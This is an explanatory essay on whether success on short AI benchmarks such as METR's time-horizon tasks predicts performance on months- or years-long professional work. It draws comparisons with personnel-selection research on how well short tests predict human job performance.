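# Does success on short benchmarks predict how AI systems perform on professional work lasting months or years?

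## The question and the argument from human test-takers

Researchers measure artificial intelligence (AI) mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems that every system attempts under the same scoring rule. Each problem would usually take a skilled person between a few seconds and a few hours, and a program does most of the marking. Professional work often takes much longer. A drug trial, a doctoral thesis or a large piece of software takes people months or years, and the later work depends on what they did earlier. Employers and universities have long used short tests to choose people for long work, but people disagree about whether AI benchmarks can be used in the same way.

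Work in computing can take minutes or years. A student answers an exam question about sorting algorithms in five minutes, and an answer key settles whether the answer is right. A programmer spends four hours looking for a fault in an unfamiliar program. She has to try things, read the results and try again, but somebody else chose the problem, and automatic tests show whether her repair works. AI agents (language models that use software tools over many steps to pursue a goal) can already do some work of this size. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that they had a 35% success rate in October on the company's own research tasks of four to eight hours. A team that spends three years building a new product has no specification that will last the whole project. Its members decide what to build, abandon parts of it, hire people, learn techniques that none of them knew at the start,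 and discover in the third year that a choice they made in the first was a mistake.

In *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks*, an essay in the AI newsletter Second Thoughts, a software founder compares two projects from their own career. Writely was small enough for the team to keep the whole system in their heads, and they did not worry about the long-term consequences of their decisions. Scalyr took dozens of engineers ten years, or about 100 person-years. The founder doubts that they could have built Scalyr in 2005, when they built Writely. They first needed the lessons they learned from large projects at Google, and they had to learn more while building Scalyr. This is one person's recollection, but that person had already succeeded at a smaller project.

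The long project differs from the four-hour repair in other ways too. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that people at work may not know at first which task needs doing, and may disagree afterwards about whether they did it well. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes a list in which the evaluation group METR says that very few of its own benchmark tasks penalize mistakes and none involves dealing with other autonomous agents.

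### The argument in steps

The case for trusting short tests comes from people. A graduate who does well on the bar exam will probably make a competent lawyer. The Conversation (2026) grants that much before denying that the same inference works for AI. For people, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Measurement premise: a short test score reflects a general ability.
2. Transfer premise: that ability also drives long work.
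3. Companion premise: whatever else long work needs tends to accompany the ability.
4. Therefore, a high scorer will probably do well at long work.

Psychologists' standard way of supporting the measurement premise is to treat an ability as a construct, a quantity that test answers indicate but nobody can observe directly. One answer is a poor indicator, but many together are a better one. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies the same reasoning to the capabilities of language models. According to *Position* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025), test designers write questions that should vary with the trait, give them to a sample of the intended population, check that the answers fit their model of the trait, and revise. Only then can they use the scores to predict anything, and only for that population. An essay in Communications of the ACM calls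 the old exams the best available proxies for a person's general knowledge and skill in a domain. That seems about right for the people who usually sit the exams, but the same proxies may be untested for everyone else.

The transfer premise is attractive because a three-year project contains thousands of short problems, and someone who gets most of them wrong will not finish. This shows that skill at short problems is necessary for such a project, but not that it is sufficient.

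The companion premise has to cover the difference, and people who make the argument usually leave it unstated. An employer who sees an excellent exam result does not check whether the applicant can remember on Thursday what happened on Monday, or will notice after two weeks that an approach is failing. One reason is that some useful abilities rise and fall together in people. The post *the length of horizons* gives the example of working memory, which limits many complex mental tasks and correlates with overall cognitive ability. The other reason is that nearly every adult has the remaining abilities to some degree, so an employer does not need to ask whether good test-takers can form lasting memories.

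Neither reason automatically applies to AI. The same post describes hypothetical aliens with vastly larger working memories than ours. Differences in working memory among them could be almost useless for predicting how well they think, because something else would limit their thinking. Language models provide an early real example. By 2018 they had passed human performance on a reading comprehension benchmark but were still useless for most tasks, according to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*. Those models were far weaker than today's, so the example shows only that the inference from a high score to broader ability can fail, not how often it fails now, which is an empirical question.

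### Four meanings of "long"

"Long" can refer to human time, meaning how long a skilled person takes to do a task. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, uses this meaning for its best-known measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length, in human time, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. The 80% time horizon is shorter because it requires a higher success rate. A two-hour horizon measures the difficulty of the work, not how long an agent runs or can be left alone. Agents typically finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do.

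The time a person needs for a task also depends on how well they know the project. METR's comparison is with low-context work, the kind done by a new hire or contractor who has little beyond written instructions. Someone doing high-context work already knows the project well and may need far less time for the same job.

Length can also mean the number of dependent steps. In METR's example, solving 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems would take one person 1,000 hours, but METR counts it as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, which 1,000 people could finish in an hour. A typical long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. Long-horizon work has steps that depend on each other in this way and lasts from days to years.

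Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of research on long tasks, define a task's horizon as the number of successive decisions or actions that lead from start to completion. This number is hard to pin down because an agent that makes mistakes takes more steps. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) therefore counts the fewest actions the best possible strategy would need, so that an agent's mistakes don't make the task look longer. The count matters because every step is another chance to make a fatal error, meaning one that can't be repaired. The hazard rate is the chance of such an error per unit of task length, given that none has happened yet.

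Elapsed time is a separate measure. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* follows an agent run that took 98 actions and 22 minutes. The run changed only two things in the outside world, renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person, and those changes were what mattered. A medical trial with a five-year follow-up, by contrast, may leave its organisers idle for weeks at a time, and thinking faster would not shorten the follow-up.

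The trial also has a long delay before feedback, but short tasks can have one too. A laboratory head can choose a research direction in an afternoon, perhaps in very few steps, and learn three years later that it was a bad choice. Such delays matter for training as well as testing. Developers have improved models at coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, but Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that the method is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

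None of these lengths is a property of the model alone. Chen and colleagues warn against confusing a long task with a long context (the text a model can attend to at once) or with memory that lasts from one session to the next. The survey finds that the same model completes longer tasks with a better harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and a working loop. A score on long tasks therefore measures the model and harness together.

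### What "predict" can mean

Suppose that three AI systems take the same short benchmark and then attempt a large number of year-long projects. The figures are invented.

| System | Benchmark score | Projects completed acceptably |
|---|---:|---:|
| A | 70% | 1% |
| B | 80% | 3% |
| C | 90% | 8% |

The benchmark ranks the three systems correctly, so anyone who wants the best of them should take C. Its predictive validity, the correlation between the test score and later performance, is also very high, at 0.97. But C succeeds on fewer than one in ten projects, so its 90% benchmark score is a poor estimate of its success rate on the projects. Now suppose that A, B and C are one company's releases from three successive years. The benchmark score rises by ten points a year while the project success rate nearly triples each year, so the benchmark is also a poor guide to the rate of improvement.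 With other numbers, scores could just as easily rise quickly while success on the projects didn't improve.

Employers often need an exam only to rank applicants, because they already know roughly how qualified lawyers or engineers perform on the job. No one has comparable knowledge of how AI systems perform on projects lasting years. A company deciding whether to give such a project to an AI system needs to know the level of performance, and a forecaster needs to know the rate. Researchers can rank systems by a general score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks, but a high rank would not show the company how well a system would do the project.

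The measured time horizon depends heavily on the choice of tasks. Epoch AI calculates that if researchers had used chess as the measure, computers of the early 1990s would have appeared to have time horizons of hours or days. The conversion from chess strength to hours is speculative, but nobody thinks those computers could have done a day's office work. The time horizon also depends on how the work is scored. METR found that agents do substantially worse when an expert judges whether their work is usable (holistic scoring) than when automatic tests decide whether it passes (algorithmic scoring). The growth rate may generalize better than the time horizon itself. METR reports similar exponential growth in several domains, although their time horizons differ in length, and Epoch AI also puts more weight on METR's estimate of how fast the horizon doubles than on the horizon itself.

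### An early scale based on human time

Before METR published its measure, Richard Ngo's *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023) proposed grading AI by how long human experts get for a task. The term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) suggests a single threshold, which Ngo wanted to replace with a scale. A system is a "t-AGI" if, on most cognitive tasks, it beats most human experts who have time t. The time limit applies only to the experts. A one-second AGI would beat most experts at recognising objects in pictures, a one-hour AGI at taking exams and writing short articles, and a one-month AGI at founding a startup or writing a large software application.

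This is more demanding than a time horizon, which rests on a particular set of tasks and a chosen success rate. It also assumes that AI will become able to do tasks of equal human length at roughly similar times. Steven Byrnes objected in the replies that the content of the month matters more than its length. Summarising a 10,000-page book might take a person a month but soon be easy for AI. Byrnes had also spent a month or two working out how to think about a new kind of lidar, a laser-based distance sensor, and could then draw on that learning to answer questions about it almost instantly. Ngo replied that the scale already treats such research as a one-month task, but conceded that it implies AI will become able to do different one-month tasks closer together in time than one would otherwise expect.

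Daniel Kokotajlo disagreed with Ngo about the rate. Ngo guessed that t would start at one second and grow tenfold every year and a half, so AI would be able to do coherent work over several days in six or seven years. Kokotajlo expected growth to start slowly and then accelerate, partly because systems that were very good at all 2,000-second tasks would need only a little more scaling and tuning to manage much longer ones. Starting from 2023, Ngo's guess puts t at a minute or two by early 2026. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 that February was 12 hours, though Lee reports a range of 5 to 66 hours. The comparison makes AI look more capable than it is, since METR's tasks come mainly from software and a t-AGI has to outperform people on most cognitive tasks. Even so, the gap is hard to reconcile with Ngo's pace unless software is very unusual.

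Ngo's scale more or less stops at a year because, he argued, longer projects almost always break down into subtasks that people can do without knowing the whole. If that were also true of shorter projects, good scores on short tasks would be nearly enough to predict performance on long ones. Epoch AI points out the absurd conclusion that a system able to do every one-second task could then automate the entire economy. Somebody would still have to divide the work, tell each worker what they needed to know, and figure out which of a million tiny decisions had caused a failure.

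## How well short tests predict years of human work

Schmidt and Hunter (1998), in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, summarised 85 years of research on how well 19 ways of choosing employees predict job performance. They put the correlation between general mental ability and job performance at 0.51, which became the standard figure. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, lowered it to 0.31, mainly by undoing one statistical correction. The researchers disagree about how to account for the applicants whom employers rejected, since none of the studies could observe how they would have performed.

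### How a validity study works

A researcher gives a test to some of the people in one job, asks their supervisors to rate each person's overall performance, and correlates the scores with the ratings. The correlation is the test's predictive validity, or validity for short. Single studies are small. For example, the older studies of the General Aptitude Test Battery, a US government test, covered about 75 workers each. Researchers therefore average many studies in a meta-analysis.

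In a predictive study, researchers test people first and collect the ratings later. In a concurrent study, they test current employees and collect ratings at about the same time. Between 74% and 98% of the studies in the meta-analyses that Sackett and colleagues checked were concurrent. Most of this literature therefore shows that people who score well now are doing well now, while employers want to know how well applicants will do later. The delay may not matter much, though. Sackett, Berry and colleagues note in *A reply to commentaries on “Revisiting the design of selection systems”* that the Aptitude Test Battery studies gave similar validities whether they tested new or established employees.

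The raw correlation between ability test scores and supervisors' ratings understates how well the tests predict job performance, for two reasons. One is that the ratings are noisy. When two supervisors rate the same workers, their ratings correlate at only about 0.60. Researchers estimate the correlation with a perfect rating by dividing the raw correlation by the square root of 0.60. In the ability studies that Sackett and colleagues combined, the raw correlation averaged 0.24, and this correction alone produces their estimate of 0.31 (0.24/√0.60).

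Schmidt and Hunter's estimate also includes a correction for range restriction. An employer who hires on a test never sees how the low scorers would have done, and the correlation among the people who remain is weaker than it would be among all applicants. Let U be the standard deviation of the applicants' scores divided by that of the employees' scores. The usual correction for direct selection on the test is then:

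corrected r = U × r / √(1 + r²(U² − 1))

If a firm hires the top half of applicants on the test itself, its employees have only 0.60 of the applicants' spread in test scores, so U is 1.67. The correction then raises an observed correlation of 0.30 to 0.46. If the firm instead hires the top half on an interview that correlates at 0.50 with the test, its employees keep 0.92 of the spread, and the correction raises 0.30 only to 0.32. The size of the correction therefore depends heavily on how the firm chose its employees, which the researcher often doesn't know.

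### The dispute over the correction

Schmidt and Hunter took their 0.51 from Hunter's 1983 analysis of the Aptitude Test Battery studies. The employers in those studies had not used the test to hire. Hunter had no scores from applicants, so he pooled workers from all the jobs and treated their spread of scores as the applicants' spread. Workers in a typical study had only 0.67 of that spread. Sackett and colleagues object that employers could narrow the range that much only by selecting on something almost identical to the test and rejecting most applicants. The same procedure gave 0.94 in a later batch of 264 studies, which leaves very little to correct. Sackett and colleagues made no correction where they lacked a sound basis for one.

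Other psychologists had been arguing for a higher estimate. Hunter, Schmidt and Le concluded in 2006 that earlier meta-analyses had underestimated the correlation by about 25%. Cucina and Hayes defend Hunter's pooling in *Rumors of general mental ability’s demise are the next red herring*. State unemployment offices used the test to refer unemployed people to employers, so the relevant applicants were arguably the whole workforce.

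Ones and Viswesvaran, in *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, argue that concurrent and predictive studies give similar raw correlations and so must have similar range restriction. Sackett and colleagues answer that this combines two kinds of predictive study. An older meta-analysis found a raw validity of 0.34 in concurrent studies, 0.30 in predictive studies where employers had not hired on the test, and 0.26 where they had. Sackett and colleagues also cite a reanalysis of Hunter's material which, after an adjustment, puts the workers' spread of test scores at 0.86 of the applicants'. Correcting 0.31 for this restriction would raise it to about 0.35. This looks like a good reason to give up 0.51 as an estimate for supervisors' ratings, though it doesn't show that 0.31 is exact. The critics haven't conceded, and several of them co-wrote *In defence of cognitive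 ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025).

The uncorrected correlations have also fallen. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) combines 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people, and reports a correlation with job performance of 0.16 before correction and 0.22 after. One explanation is that universities now do much of the selecting. In *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates and General Mental Ability*, Steel and Fariborzi (2024) found that applicants for the same occupation have become more alike in ability, which they attribute to rising education and to employers who demand degrees. If so, ability may correlate only weakly with performance among today's applicants and still have strongly affected who could apply.

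### What the correlations are worth to an employer

If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, an applicant who scores one standard deviation above average is ahead of about 84% of the others. With a correlation of r, her expected performance is r standard deviations above average, and her actual performance varies around that with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). Her chance of performing better than average is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below r/√(1 − r²). This is 63% for r = 0.31, 72% for r = 0.51, and 59% for this century's figure of 0.22.

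A coin flip would give 50%. A firm that hires hundreds of people a year can profit from a 63% chance, but that gives little assurance to someone choosing one person for a three-year project.

*Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares the old and revised estimates for other selection methods. The last column below shows the result of the same calculation for someone one standard deviation above average on each measure.

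| Selection method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Chance of above-average performance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 68% |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 67% |
| Work sample test | 0.54 | 0.33 | 64% |
| General mental ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 63% |
| Conscientiousness questionnaire | 0.31 | 0.21 | 59% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 58% |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | 53% |

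Work sample tests, in which applicants do a piece of the actual job, ranked first in 1998, but on the revised figures they barely beat abstract reasoning tests. The two best methods are now job knowledge tests and interviews with a fixed list of questions. Both draw on the applicant's past, since job knowledge takes time to acquire and an interviewer can ask what the applicant did when a project went wrong. The number of years someone has spent in the job, however, barely predicts performance.

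Small gaps in the table mean little because researchers studied the methods in different jobs. Validity also varies a lot between settings. For structured interviews, it ranges from 0.18 to 0.66 across the middle 80% of settings.

### Good performances and good years

Much of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as doing a job well. Cucina and Hayes think supervisors' ratings are a poor measure, because office politics and bias affect them and supervisors don't see everything. They recommend hands-on tests, in which a trained observer watches someone do a task and checks off the steps. In studies Hunter collected, ability correlated at 0.49 with hands-on tests (3,281 people) and at 0.27 with supervisors' ratings (3,605 people). Both figures are corrected for noise but not for range restriction.

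The higher number, 0.49, is weaker evidence about long work than it looks, because a hands-on test is itself short. It mostly shows that one short test predicts another. Sackett and colleagues give the example of a soldier who has to repair a broken radio while an observer watches. Most soldiers will try hard for that long, so the test measures what psychologists call maximum performance. Typical performance is the average over an extended period, and it depends more on effort.

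Cucina and Hayes doubt that hands-on tests purely measure people's best effort. Researchers often tell participants that the results are for research only, which gives them little reason to try their hardest. In a large US Army project, temperament also correlated more strongly with proficiency measures that included hands-on tests (about 0.25) than with ratings by supervisors and peers (0.18). The point is fair, but hands-on tests still cover short tasks, such as an afternoon's repair, rather than a year's work.

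Supervisors' ratings do cover months or years of work, but that work may consist entirely of short tasks. Sackett and colleagues cite a study of supermarket cashiers in which the number of items processed per minute in one week correlated at 0.80 with the number in another. A cashier's year is about fifty weeks of work, none of which depends much on the week before, rather like METR's 1,000 separate maths problems. Cucina and Hayes found that most of the jobs in the Aptitude Test Battery studies were entry-level. Only 4% of the studies concerned jobs that required a degree. The best-known number in the field is therefore weak evidence about the kind of project that people now want to give to AI agents.

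### Outcomes years later

A few researchers have followed people long enough to see their careers. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth began in 1971, with a plan to follow more than 5,000 talented people for 50 years. *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* explains that the researchers found four of their five cohorts by giving the SAT, a US college admission test, to 7th graders, who were about 12 or 13. The test was hard enough at that age to separate the very good from the exceptional. The fifth cohort consisted of select graduate students in science and engineering, so that the researchers could check whether their findings held for people they had not found through childhood tests.

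*Sustained Attention in Intellectually Gifted Children Assessed Using a Continuous Performance Test* reports that people from the talent searches earned PhDs at 50 times the rate of the general population. Those the SAT identified at age 13 later had accomplishments comparable to those of students from top graduate programmes. A doctorate takes years of work, and few short tests have predicted outcomes so well that far ahead.

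But this compares extreme scorers with everybody else. If one person in a hundred earns a doctorate, 50 times that rate means that half the extreme scorers earned one and half did not. Scores don't separate two ordinary job applicants this sharply. The children also differed from their classmates in ways other than their scores. Some received special schooling, and parents who enter a 12-year-old for a college admission test probably help in other ways.

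The link is weaker among people who have already reached graduate school. Kuncel, Hezlett and Ones (2001) combined studies of the Graduate Record Examination, a US admission test for graduate programmes, and found that it predicted students' grades better than it predicted whether they finished their degrees. Part of the gap arises because a yes-or-no outcome limits how high a correlation can go. Another plausible reason is that a doctoral student can pass every course and still fail to finish a thesis.

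Creative work may call for different tests. In 1959 researchers gave the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking to 69 high school students in Minnesota, and about two-thirds of them took part in a follow-up seven years later. *What do educators need to know about the Torrance Tests* reports that the creativity scores correlated at 0.34 to 0.48 with later creative achievements, compared with 0.09 to 0.37 for intelligence, school achievement and nominations by classmates. The follow-up included only about 46 people, so this is weak evidence at most.

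In *Adding a Dimension*, Hulin, Henry and Noon reviewed how the validity of tests changes over time and with repeated assessments of performance, and found that it generally declines. Keil and Cortina (2001) also found that the validity of ability tests tended to fall with time. This may happen because the work demands other abilities once people have learned the basics, or because the people themselves change.

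People's relative standing on cognitive tests changes rather slowly. *The Stability of Cognitive Abilities* (Breit, Scherrer and colleagues, 2024), a meta-analysis of studies that tested the same people repeatedly, reports a correlation of 0.76 between scores five years apart for people aged 20. If changes in the people were the only thing weakening the prediction, a validity of 0.31 would fall to about 0.24 over those five years. The drop would be smaller if some of the change in scores is measurement error.

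A job's demands may also change less over time than the older reviews imply. Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald (2024), in *The Validity of General Cognitive Ability Predicting Job-Specific Performance Is Stable*, examined 10,088 people in 31 military occupations and found that ability predicted performance about equally well regardless of how long they had served. This does not strictly contradict the older reviews, because comparing people with different amounts of experience is not the same as assessing one group repeatedly. Whether validity declines in ordinary jobs is unsettled, but nobody seems to have found that it collapses.

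### Why the link exists

The measurement premise, that a score on a short test reflects a general ability, is well supported for people. In 1960 the researchers of Project TALENT gave 59 tests to more than 300,000 American high school students, on subjects from abstract reasoning to farming and etiquette. Cucina, Byle and Burtnick (2025), in *Role of Mental Abilities and Conscientiousness in Explaining College Grades*, used these tests to predict the college grades of 35,446 participants who had a bachelor's degree by the five-year follow-up. A single general score, computed without the tests of factual knowledge, correlated at 0.32 with the grades, and the specific tests mostly added nothing to its predictions. This would be expected if people who are strong in one ability tend to be strong in others, so that a test of one ability indirectly tests the rest.

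Learning explains a good part of why short tests predict people's performance at work. Cucina and Hayes report a correlation of about 0.50 between general ability and job knowledge, and ability tests predict success in training better than they predict supervisors' ratings. People who learn quickly know more after a year in the job. Many short tests also partly measure past learning that took a long time. A vocabulary question takes ten seconds to answer, but a person who gets a hard one right has probably been reading for years.

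Short tests therefore help predict how people will rank over years of work, but only modestly. A correlation of 0.31 accounts for about 10% of the variation in people's rated performance, and even 0.51 would account for only 26%.

The weakest premise is that people with high ability also tend to have the other traits needed for long projects. Work that lasts years obviously requires conscientiousness, the tendency to be organised, careful and persistent, but conscientiousness is barely correlated with ability. Sackett and colleagues note that correlations between cognitive and noncognitive measures are small. In the Project TALENT data, conscientiousness correlated at 0.17 with college grades and helped predict them independently of ability. If conscientiousness and ability were unrelated, together they would correlate with grades at about 0.36, compared with 0.32 for ability alone.

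Cucina and colleagues also tested whether performance is motivation multiplied by ability, which would make great ability nearly useless to someone with no motivation. They found no such interaction. But their sample contained only college graduates, so it probably included no one who lacked motivation entirely. The grades were also self-reported, and the data are more than sixty years old.

College admissions show a similar pattern. High school grades reflect years of attendance and schoolwork, while the SAT takes a few hours. In a large study that Cucina and colleagues cite, the two predicted first-year college grades almost equally well, with correlations of 0.370 for high school grades and 0.367 for the SAT. Combining them raised the correlation to 0.468, so each evidently contains information that the other lacks.

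Employers can manage with short tests because they rarely rely on them alone. An applicant with a degree has already finished something that took years, and an interviewer can ask about the rest of her record. People who lack the persistence for long work have often dropped out before they apply, so the test doesn't need to identify them. In calculations by Sackett and colleagues, combining six kinds of evidence, including an ability test, interviews, life history and integrity tests, gives a validity of 0.61, compared with 0.56 when the ability test is left out.

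## Why the human pattern may not hold for AI systems

Employers can assume many things about a human applicant that no test measures, but they can't assume the same things about an AI system. Critics have disputed all three premises of the argument from human test-takers, and some replies to these critics are much stronger than others.

### Memorised answers and heavy practice

The measurement premise depends on test-takers having to work out most of the answers. A language model has read so much that it may recall an answer a lawyer would have to think about. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a report on when AI might transform the economy, Cotra (2020) calculated that OpenAI's GPT-3 processed as much text in training as a person could read in about 3,000 years. GPT-3 was still much less useful than a person in almost any job involving language.

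Some models have also seen test material during training. Chen and colleagues cite research that found a substantial share of the reported successes on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs to fix, came from weak tests or leaked training data.

Practice is harder to detect, because a model can practise heavily without ever seeing a test question. In *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel remarked that models seem smarter than their economic impact would imply. Sutskever, a former chief scientist of OpenAI, responded by comparing two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises the techniques and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever and Patel both expected the second student to have the better career. Sutskever thinks models are like the first student, only more so, because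 developers collect every contest problem they can find and then generate more.

The two students have similar scores, but talent is the most likely explanation for a high score after 100 hours of practice, while the practice itself explains much of a high score after 10,000 hours.

Reinforcement learning makes this kind of practice easy to provide. Developers give the model a problem, let it take perhaps thousands of actions, and run a program that grades the result. They then adjust the model to make the actions in successful attempts more likely, and repeat the process with more problems. This requires a large supply of problems that can be graded easily. Benchmark designers need the same thing, so the skills that are easiest to train are also the easiest to test. Sutskever suspects that developers add to the overlap, often inadvertently, by choosing training tasks that will improve benchmark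 scores at release. *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* describes a supply chain of companies that now build practice environments for skills such as using a web browser or making financial models in Excel.

Training an AI system to complete short tasks can leave it unable to complete longer ones. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026), researchers trained a small language model on four-step tasks until it completed all of them. It then completed 25% of eight-step tasks and no sixteen-step tasks. Accumulated mistakes can't fully explain this. Even when the researchers gave the model a correct record of the earlier steps and asked only for the next action, its choices past the fourth step were correct 68.8% of the time in the eight-step tasks and 50.4% in the sixteen-step tasks. But this model had only 1.7 billion parameters (the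 numbers adjusted during training), and larger models may generalise better.

One reply is that developers can train models on more kinds of work. If contest problems don't teach a model to build good applications, developers can train it on building applications too, and eventually little professional work would be unfamiliar to it. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) also provides evidence against pure memorisation. It describes agents completing software work that would take people months or years, including some tasks for which the internet had no results to copy. Still, developers train models most on software tasks that a program can check, so these cases don't rebut Sutskever's argument.

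If all developers drill their models about equally on problems like those in a benchmark, the benchmark may still rank the models largely correctly, but its scores would overstate how well they all do on unfamiliar work. A developer could test how much this practice matters by taking two models with equal benchmark scores, one of which had practiced far more on similar problems, and giving both work unlike anything in their training. If Sutskever's comparison holds, the model with more practice will do worse.

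### Feedback that comes late

The transfer premise is that the ability behind good short work also drives good long work. A model gets much of its ability from training, and long tasks are harder to train on. In ordinary reinforcement learning, as Sutskever describes it, a model may take hundreds of thousands of actions and learn nothing until a program grades its solution. That one grade then applies to every action, good or bad. For a three-year project, people often can't agree on the grade, and a failing grade doesn't show which decision was the mistake.

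Emadi (2026) proves that the signal connecting an early step to the final outcome decays exponentially with the number of steps between them. Running many attempts in parallel offsets this decay only logarithmically. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) describes a simulated task that took over 12 million attempts to produce one success. A model that never succeeds gets no reward to learn from.

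Cotra had already tried to estimate what late feedback would cost. Her "effective horizon length", in the definition quoted in the AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon*, is how much data a model must process, on average, to tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. She measured it in subjective seconds, meaning seconds of experience at human speed. Her formula was:

training computation = F × H × K × P^α

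F is the computation the model uses per subjective second, H is the effective horizon length, and P is the number of parameters. K and α are constants that determine how many rounds of feedback a model with P parameters needs. In one of her examples, a model with 3 billion parameters learns to master new video games as quickly as a person. She assumed an H of one hour and got a training cost of $200 million. With the same formula, an H of one second would give about $60,000, and an H of one year would give nearly $2 trillion.

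She considered anything from one second to several years plausible for an AI that could transform the economy. She took the long values seriously mainly because such an AI would probably have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. Evolution produced that ability in animals whose generations lasted months or years, so it might take similarly long to tell which of two models was the better learner.

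Cotra also explained how developers might avoid the delay. Adults praise children for doing homework that will pay off only years later, and human raters can reward a model's early steps in the same way. Some skills also generalise from short problems to long ones, as the rules of arithmetic do. Epoch's *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* found that her formula had weak theoretical support and that measurements were inconclusive. Its author doubted that anyone could use the formula for forecasting, partly because developers can do most of the training on shorter tasks. People learning to run a company probably also get much of their feedback within days or weeks.

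Progress in 2025 and 2026 counts against the simplest version of the idea, that a model must wait as long for feedback in training as its eventual tasks will last. METR's 12-hour estimate from February 2026 describes what a finished model can do, which can differ greatly from Cotra's H, the delay before feedback during training. Developers first train a language model to predict text, with feedback after every word or fragment of a word, so much of the training behind those 12-hour tasks involved almost no delay.

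Even where a delay increases the computation needed, it may not hold progress back for long. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares Cotra's forecast with later data and finds that effective computation, which counts both hardware and better algorithms, has grown 10.7-fold a year. In Cotra's formula, going from an hour's delay to a year's multiplies the computation needed by almost 9,000, an increase that growth at that rate would cover in a little under four years. If the computation needed instead rises exponentially with the number of steps, as in Emadi's result, this growth won't be enough.

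Longer tasks seem to need more training computation. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) found a roughly linear relationship between the logarithm of training computation and the logarithm of the time horizon within two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. But the models in a family differ mainly in size, so this doesn't show that long tasks need more computation because feedback comes late.

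Redwood Research's estimates are more informative about feedback. For software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, it estimates a 50% time horizon around 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, as one would expect if feedback were the main constraint. Its impression, though, is that agents do far better when they can check their own work as they go, and that it matters less whether developers can check the work during training.

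Developers are training AI systems for longer tasks. *KLong* (2026) trains an agent on very long tasks, some of which take more than 12 hours, which makes ordinary reinforcement learning infeasible. It stops early attempts at a time limit, grades the partial results, and raises the limit in stages. *R-Horizon* (2025) makes long training problems by chaining short ones together. *h1* (2025) reached high performance on long problems by training mostly on short examples, but used more computation. *Depth Before Breadth* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts training near the end of successful attempts and works backwards, so that the agent always starts close to a position from which it can already finish.

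These methods make Cotra's worry less serious for tasks that somebody has already completed or can grade in parts. Du and colleagues' method needs successful attempts to work back from, and progressive point matching can take its intermediate goals from a human solution, but no solution exists yet for research that no one has done.

A writer for Epoch suggests training models on one task with rewards at different delays. If the cost of training rises with the delay even when developers use the best shortcuts, Cotra's idea is essentially right. Forecasters can also track whether AI improves as quickly at choosing research directions as it does at programming.

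### Abilities that people have together

A related premise is that people who score high also tend to have the other abilities long work needs. Sutskever recalled reading about a man who lost his emotions to brain damage. The man remained articulate and seemed fine on tests, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Although this is a second-hand anecdote about one patient, it suggests that even a person can test well and lack other abilities that long work needs. Nothing guarantees that training will give a model all of them.

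Patel's best-known example is learning on the job. In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he described spending over a hundred hours trying to get language models to help produce his show. He rated them 5 out of 10 at tasks such as tidying transcripts and picking clips. A human editor who started at that level would improve, as his own editors had, mostly by noticing small things for themselves. The models improved only within a session. If Patel rewrote a few paragraphs of an essay, the model's next suggestions were good, but by the end of the session it had lost what it had learned about his taste.

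He compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and writing down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and has to play Charlie Parker on the first attempt, but nobody learns the saxophone this way, however good the notes become.

Ryan Greenblatt answered in the comments that the difference is one of degree. People learn at work by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, and developers could train a model on the results of its own work in much the same way. The model would learn more slowly, because current models are worse at judging their own results and get less from each example, but both weaknesses are shrinking. Greenblatt added that in most useful work, including programming, something other than learning on the job limits AI. But he conceded much of the case against the companion premise when he accepted that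 doing well with quick feedback and doing well with slow feedback are closely correlated in people, and that AI tends to be worse with slow feedback.

Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI video editor would understand his preferences after six months on the job as well as a human editor would. A company could test something similar now by keeping one model in one job for six months, with whatever notes it accumulates, and comparing its improvement with a new employee's.

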